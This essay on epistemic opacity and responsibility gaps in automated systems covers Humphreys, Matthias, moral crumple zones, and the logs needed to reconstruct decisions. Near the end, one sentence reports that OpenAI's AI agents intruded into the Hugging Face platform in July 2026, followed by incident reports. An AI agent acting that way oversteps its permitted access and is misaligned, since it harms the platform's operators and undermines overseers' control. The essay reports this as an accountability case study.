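A spending cap that has held through thousands of tests will still let some harm through, because an agent can do damage without exceeding it. If nobody could follow the decision as it happened, people can hold someone to account only by reconstructing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an explanation when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to work out who was responsible. Wiener warned that criticism of a fast machine may come too late to matter, but that depends on what the criticism is for. An explanation a month after a car crash can't prevent an injury, but it can help the injured passenger claim damages.

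### Opaque in the afternoon, clear by autumn

Whether people can understand a decision later depends on what kept them from understanding it at the time. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines the problem for scientists who rely on computers. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if

X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that are relevant to justifying its result.

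The definition refers to a person and a time. The same process can therefore be opaque to a trader and clear to its programmer, or opaque at 2:45 p.m. and clear by the autumn. What counts as relevant also varies, so one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

Humphreys also defines a stronger form. A process is essentially opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all its relevant elements. This definition doesn't mention a time, so waiting won't help. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are opaque in this way, because their steps are so fast and so complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them.

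Durán and Formanek (2018) point out in *Grounds for Trust* that people can fail to know the steps for two reasons. They may lack access to the steps, for instance because a computer generates and discards them too quickly. Or they may have access but be unable to survey the steps, that is, to check them all in a finite time.

A recording lets people examine decisions that were made too fast to follow. If a program makes 1,000 decisions a second and stores a kilobyte about each, it produces about 86 gigabytes of records a day, which fit on an ordinary disk. But someone who spent a minute on each decision would need 164 years without sleep to read one day's records. Investigators can still use the records because they can usually start from the decisions that did harm.

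Investigators have an easier job than the people who tested the program. Durán and Formanek cite John Symons and Jack Horner, who argue that nobody could check every possible path through a piece of software within a human timescale. If a program can go one of two ways at 60 points, it has 2⁶⁰ possible paths, and a computer testing a million paths a second would need more than 36,000 years to try them all. An investigator with good records has to follow only the path the program took, which involves 60 choices.

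Julian Newman, in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, blames opacity in simulations on poor software engineering rather than on human limitations. Knight Capital's forgotten Power Peg code fits his argument, since staff might have found the fault sooner in a tidier system. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose, so a programmer can use one part of a system without knowing how the others work. An investigator can still look up those details if somebody has documented them.

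### Which opacity more time would cure

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, asked where opacity comes from. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), she distinguished three sources.

| Source of opacity | Example | Would more time cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy by a company or government | A lender won't reveal how it scores borrowers | Not by itself, because somebody has to make the lender disclose its method |
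| Lack of technical skill | A judge can't read a program's code | Mostly, because the judge can appoint an expert |
| The scale and workings of machine learning | A network combines millions of numbers that don't correspond to human reasons | Partly, because experts can test the network but may never find an explanation a person can follow |

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats the opacity of machine learning as a variant of the kind Humphreys described, and recommends that policies account for the source of a particular opacity.

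Speed can also make a program opaque. Suppose a program blocks every order above £1 million, and its code is public and simple enough for any clerk to read. A clerk still can't follow the program while it handles 1,000 orders a second. This opacity disappears once she has enough time to review the orders, so it may be easier to hold someone to account for a fast program with simple rules than for a slow one whose rules nobody can interpret.

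Language models are harder to understand after the event. *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering*, a blog post from 2026, argues that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a model's output in real time, and that they probably cannot always do so afterwards. Engineers can still experiment on a saved copy of the model. If it rejected a job applicant, they can change her postcode, run it again and see whether the answer changes. This might show that her postcode made the difference but not how the model used it, and a tribunal hearing a discrimination claim may not need to know more.

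Durán and Formanek think people can justifiably trust a simulation whose steps they can't follow if they have good evidence that it is reliable. They look for this evidence in tests of the program, checks that its results are robust, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Such evidence helps an employer decide whether to use a hiring program. It helps a rejected applicant much less, because a program that is right 99 times in 100 may have been wrong about her.

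### Matthias's responsibility gap

An inquiry may explain exactly what happened and still find nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this would become more common as machines learned from experience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are in use, so their makers and operators can't predict or control what they will do in a particular situation.
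3. Human supervisors can't always make up for this, because a machine may have better information than they do, or may be too fast and complex to control in real time.
4. Therefore, for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
5. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. Therefore society faces a responsibility gap that its traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't close.

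The operating manual of an ordinary machine divides responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. If the machine works as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for what she does with it, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks learning machines disrupt this arrangement because they have to make mistakes to learn, so a manufacturer that allows such mistakes has not built the machine badly.

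One of his examples is a program that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building and adapts to the people using them. Suppose an executive misses an important meeting because she has to wait half an hour for a lift on the 34th floor. Engineers might later find that the program had learned to keep lifts on another floor, where a conference had just ended. They would then understand the delay, but this wouldn't mean that anyone had been in control of the lifts at the time.

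An inquiry can show that somebody was responsible all along, for instance by turning up a warning that the manufacturer ignored, but it can't make a person responsible if they had no control and no reason to foresee the harm. The tracing condition has the same consequence, since it depends on what somebody was in a position to understand before the harm occurred.

### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

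Many critics reply that Matthias should look for control in the decision to install a lift that learns, not in the lift's choice that morning, which nobody controlled. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame for it. In their view, the real question is whether people have built the machine so that its risks are morally acceptable.

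Suppose a company puts 1,000 delivery robots on the streets, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of injuring someone on any given day. The company can predict three or four injuries a year (1,000 × 365 ÷ 100,000 = 3.65), even though it can't predict which robot will hurt whom. It can therefore decide whether the service is worth that many injuries and whether a lower speed would reduce the number.

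Matthias anticipated this reply and rejected it in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about lifts in general doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work. He is right about the statistic, but the company, like the drunk driver, can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt.

The reply is weaker if the company could not have estimated the risk. If it released the robots without trying to find out, it was reckless. If it tested them carefully and they failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the injury may be nobody's fault, like many injuries that don't involve machines. Matthias himself says that when a remotely operated vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

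### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another way to close the gap is for someone to volunteer to take the blame. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne recalls his earlier proposal with Ryan Tonkens that a person can accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does. He also cites Maximilian Kiener, who argues that a person can do this after the event. A commander who signs an advance control directive might accept blame in advance for a gun she can't call back.

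This arrangement gives victims someone to turn to and gives the volunteer a strong reason to be careful. It makes most sense for duties such as explaining, apologising and paying, which people often take on for things they didn't do. A parent may pay for a window her child broke, for example. Punishment is different. If the commander took every reasonable precaution and the gun still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, her signature doesn't make it just to imprison her.

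The acceptance also has to be voluntary. A junior officer who must sign or lose her post has hardly volunteered, and she may be unable to pay for the harm. A company's directors are better candidates for accepting responsibility because they have more say in how a system works and more money to put right the harm it causes.

### Whether the gap is rare or harmless

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new kinds of machines. This is historically plausible, since courts and insurers adapted to railways and cars. But adapting may take them decades, and people injured in the meantime may get neither an explanation nor compensation.

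Peter Königs takes a position between Matthias and Tigard. As Champagne reports it, Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but thinks "we need not be too concerned about them". They can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, since a careless manufacturer is to blame no matter how unpredictable its machine is. He responds to the worry that people will take less care if nobody is responsible by arguing that anyone who fails to take care is still to blame.

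Champagne objects that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. On this view, responsibility is valuable because it discourages people from doing harm, so its absence must be a problem. But responsibility can discourage only harms that people could have avoided, and Königs's gaps arise when everyone has already taken reasonable care. The injured person still has a serious problem, but finding someone to blame may not solve it.

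Champagne also argues that engineers can't foresee or limit what a truly autonomous robot will do. He uses "autonomous" in a strict sense, close to having free will, and says nobody has yet built such a robot. If only robots of this kind create responsibility gaps, then trading programs and naval guns don't, and Königs is right that gaps are rare at present.

Danaher, who warned about government by algorithm, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option is terrible, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. Letting a machine choose could spare a doctor the burden of that decision. But somebody still has to write the rule the machine follows, and a hospital could protect the doctor just as well by having a committee write the rule and answer for it.

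### Blame without control

Philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible, but operators have reason to fear being blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

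*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) describes how organisations create such positions. Wagner uses "quasi-automation" for a system that makes the decisions itself but includes a person to approve them. One example is software that picks out air passengers for the police to search. An officer is formally free to ignore the software, but Wagner thinks she is very unlikely to, partly because the police use the searches to test it. She is personally liable for a wrongful search, but Wagner found no legal framework for holding the software's developers liable.

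Drivers of partly automated cars are in a similar position. Wagner cites research in which drivers took around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Drivers take their first deliberate action after 2.72 seconds on average, so a driver can have her hands on the wheel and look responsible well before she can drive safely.

Including a person in a decision can also free a company from legal duties. European data protection law gives people extra safeguards against fully automated decisions, and a company might try to avoid these safeguards by having an employee approve each decision. European data protection authorities have said that token approval doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

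Wagner suggests seven signs of quasi-automation. The person has little time, poor qualifications for the task, heavy legal liability and little support. She has to adapt to the system, lacks relevant information and can't or doesn't overrule the machine. These signs are useful, but none is proof. Surgeons, for example, are heavily liable but have a great deal of control. And if a program makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 999 times, almost as often as a reviewer who never looks. Planting errors in the program's output would distinguish the two.

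The legal scholar Melanie Fink sees a similar danger in the EU's human oversight duties. She warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes on responsibility that would otherwise fall on others. Article 14 of the AI Act gives overseers powers but doesn't guarantee them time. An employer who gave a reviewer 20 seconds could therefore cite the reviewer's power to reject the program's advice as evidence that the mistake was the reviewer's.

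Reconstruction can expose this kind of unfairness or make it worse. Investigators who look only at the last few seconds will find an operator who could have pressed a button. If they also examine her workload, her training and what was on her screen, they may find that she had no real chance to press it. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado looked beyond the crew's last minute in this way.

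Wagner recommends the "just culture" approach of European aviation law. Authorities don't punish front-line staff for actions or mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but they still punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. This gives pilots less reason to hide mistakes, so investigators learn more. But it could also let a badly run airline off lightly, so Wagner wants courts to pay more attention to the responsibility of organisations.

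### What an inquiry can repair

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is a set of four problems. It may be hard to find anyone culpable, to get an explanation from those involved, to make officials answer to the public, or to make people feel obliged to prevent harm. Reconstructing an event afterward helps most with explanations and public accountability. The prospect of an investigation may also make people more careful, but only if they expect it to succeed.

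Victims can receive compensation even if nobody is to blame. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents. If each of the delivery company's 3.65 expected injuries costs £50,000, the company could cover them by setting aside about £183 per robot each year. An inquiry would still have to establish that a robot caused the injury, but the company could pay the victim before anyone settles whether an engineer was careless.

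An inquiry can also prevent the next accident if it finishes in time. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong, which is 864 mistakes a day. If it keeps running for the roughly five months that regulators took to explain the flash crash, it will make about 130,000 more mistakes before anyone corrects it. To learn from a fast system's mistakes before it repeats them, people therefore need to stop or restrict it while they investigate.

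Some harms are irreversible, whatever an inquiry later finds. If debris from the naval gun kills a refugee, a complete record of the gun's calculations may help his family understand his death and may save someone else, but it cannot help him.

An inquiry also can't give back the chance to refuse. If a railway station scans passengers' faces without telling them, a passenger who learns this a week later can have her picture deleted and complain to a regulator, but she can no longer choose to take the bus instead. A later explanation may persuade her that the scan was justified, and she may forgive it, but she still didn't agree to it. People who object to letting a machine decide whether to kill make the most serious version of this complaint, because nobody can refuse on the victim's behalf once the machine has acted.

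*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) separates "epistemic responsibility gaps" from "control misalignments". As the names suggest, an inquiry can find out who was responsible, but it can't retroactively give control to someone who should have had it.

### Records that would make later understanding possible

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises suppliers to start by listing an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Without this list, investigators may not know where to look for records.

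To reconstruct a particular decision, they would need at least:

- **The inputs and actions, with accurate times.** If two exchanges' clocks differ by a thousandth of a second, nobody can tell which of two orders came first when they arrived ten microseconds apart.
- **A copy of the system as it was.** A program that learns may have changed by the next morning, so investigators need its code, settings and learned values from the time of the decision. For a program that makes random choices, they also need a record of those choices to repeat the run exactly.
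- **The earlier human decisions.** Investigators need to know who approved the system, who set its limits, what these people knew and which alternatives they rejected.
- **The operator's situation.** A record of what was on her screen, how long she had and how many other cases she was handling would help protect her from blame for something she couldn't control.

Somebody other than the organisation under investigation should keep a copy of the records, because the organisation might alter or delete its own. Detailed records also create risks, since they may contain customers' private data and an employer could use the operator's records to push her to work faster. Access rules could limit these risks, for instance by allowing the operator's records to be opened only after an accident.

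Even perfect records from one firm may not be enough when several firms' systems interact. Investigators can rerun one firm's trading program on the prices it received, but to find out how other firms' programs would have responded to a different order, they need those programs too.

### How soon an explanation has to come

How quickly an inquiry must finish depends on what people will do with its findings. They need to identify the system causing harm in time to prevent more. Explaining why it caused harm usually takes much longer. According to OpenAI's incident report and Fortune, OpenAI's agents intruded into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI identified them as the likely source on 20 July, and OpenAI and the outside research groups METR and Redwood published reports on 26 August.

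A person who wants to contest a decision needs the explanation before the deadline to appeal. If she has 30 days to appeal and the agency takes three months to explain its decision, the explanation comes too late for her to use in the appeal. The agency could solve this by starting the 30 days when it delivers the explanation.

Organisations also have to keep the records long enough:

time records last > time to notice the harm + time to investigate + time to appeal.

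Suppose a rejected job applicant first suspects discrimination after four months, an investigation takes five months, and an appeal takes three. The employer would have to keep its records for at least a year. If it deletes them after six months, the investigators will lose them two months into their work.

A regulator could test whether a set of records is good enough by giving it to two teams of investigators who don't communicate. Each team would explain the accident and then predict what a saved copy of the system would do if someone changed one input or limit. If the teams agreed and their predictions were correct, the regulator would have good reason to let the system run again with the fault corrected. If they disagreed, the regulator would need better records or a simpler system before it could rely on being able to explain the next accident after it happened.
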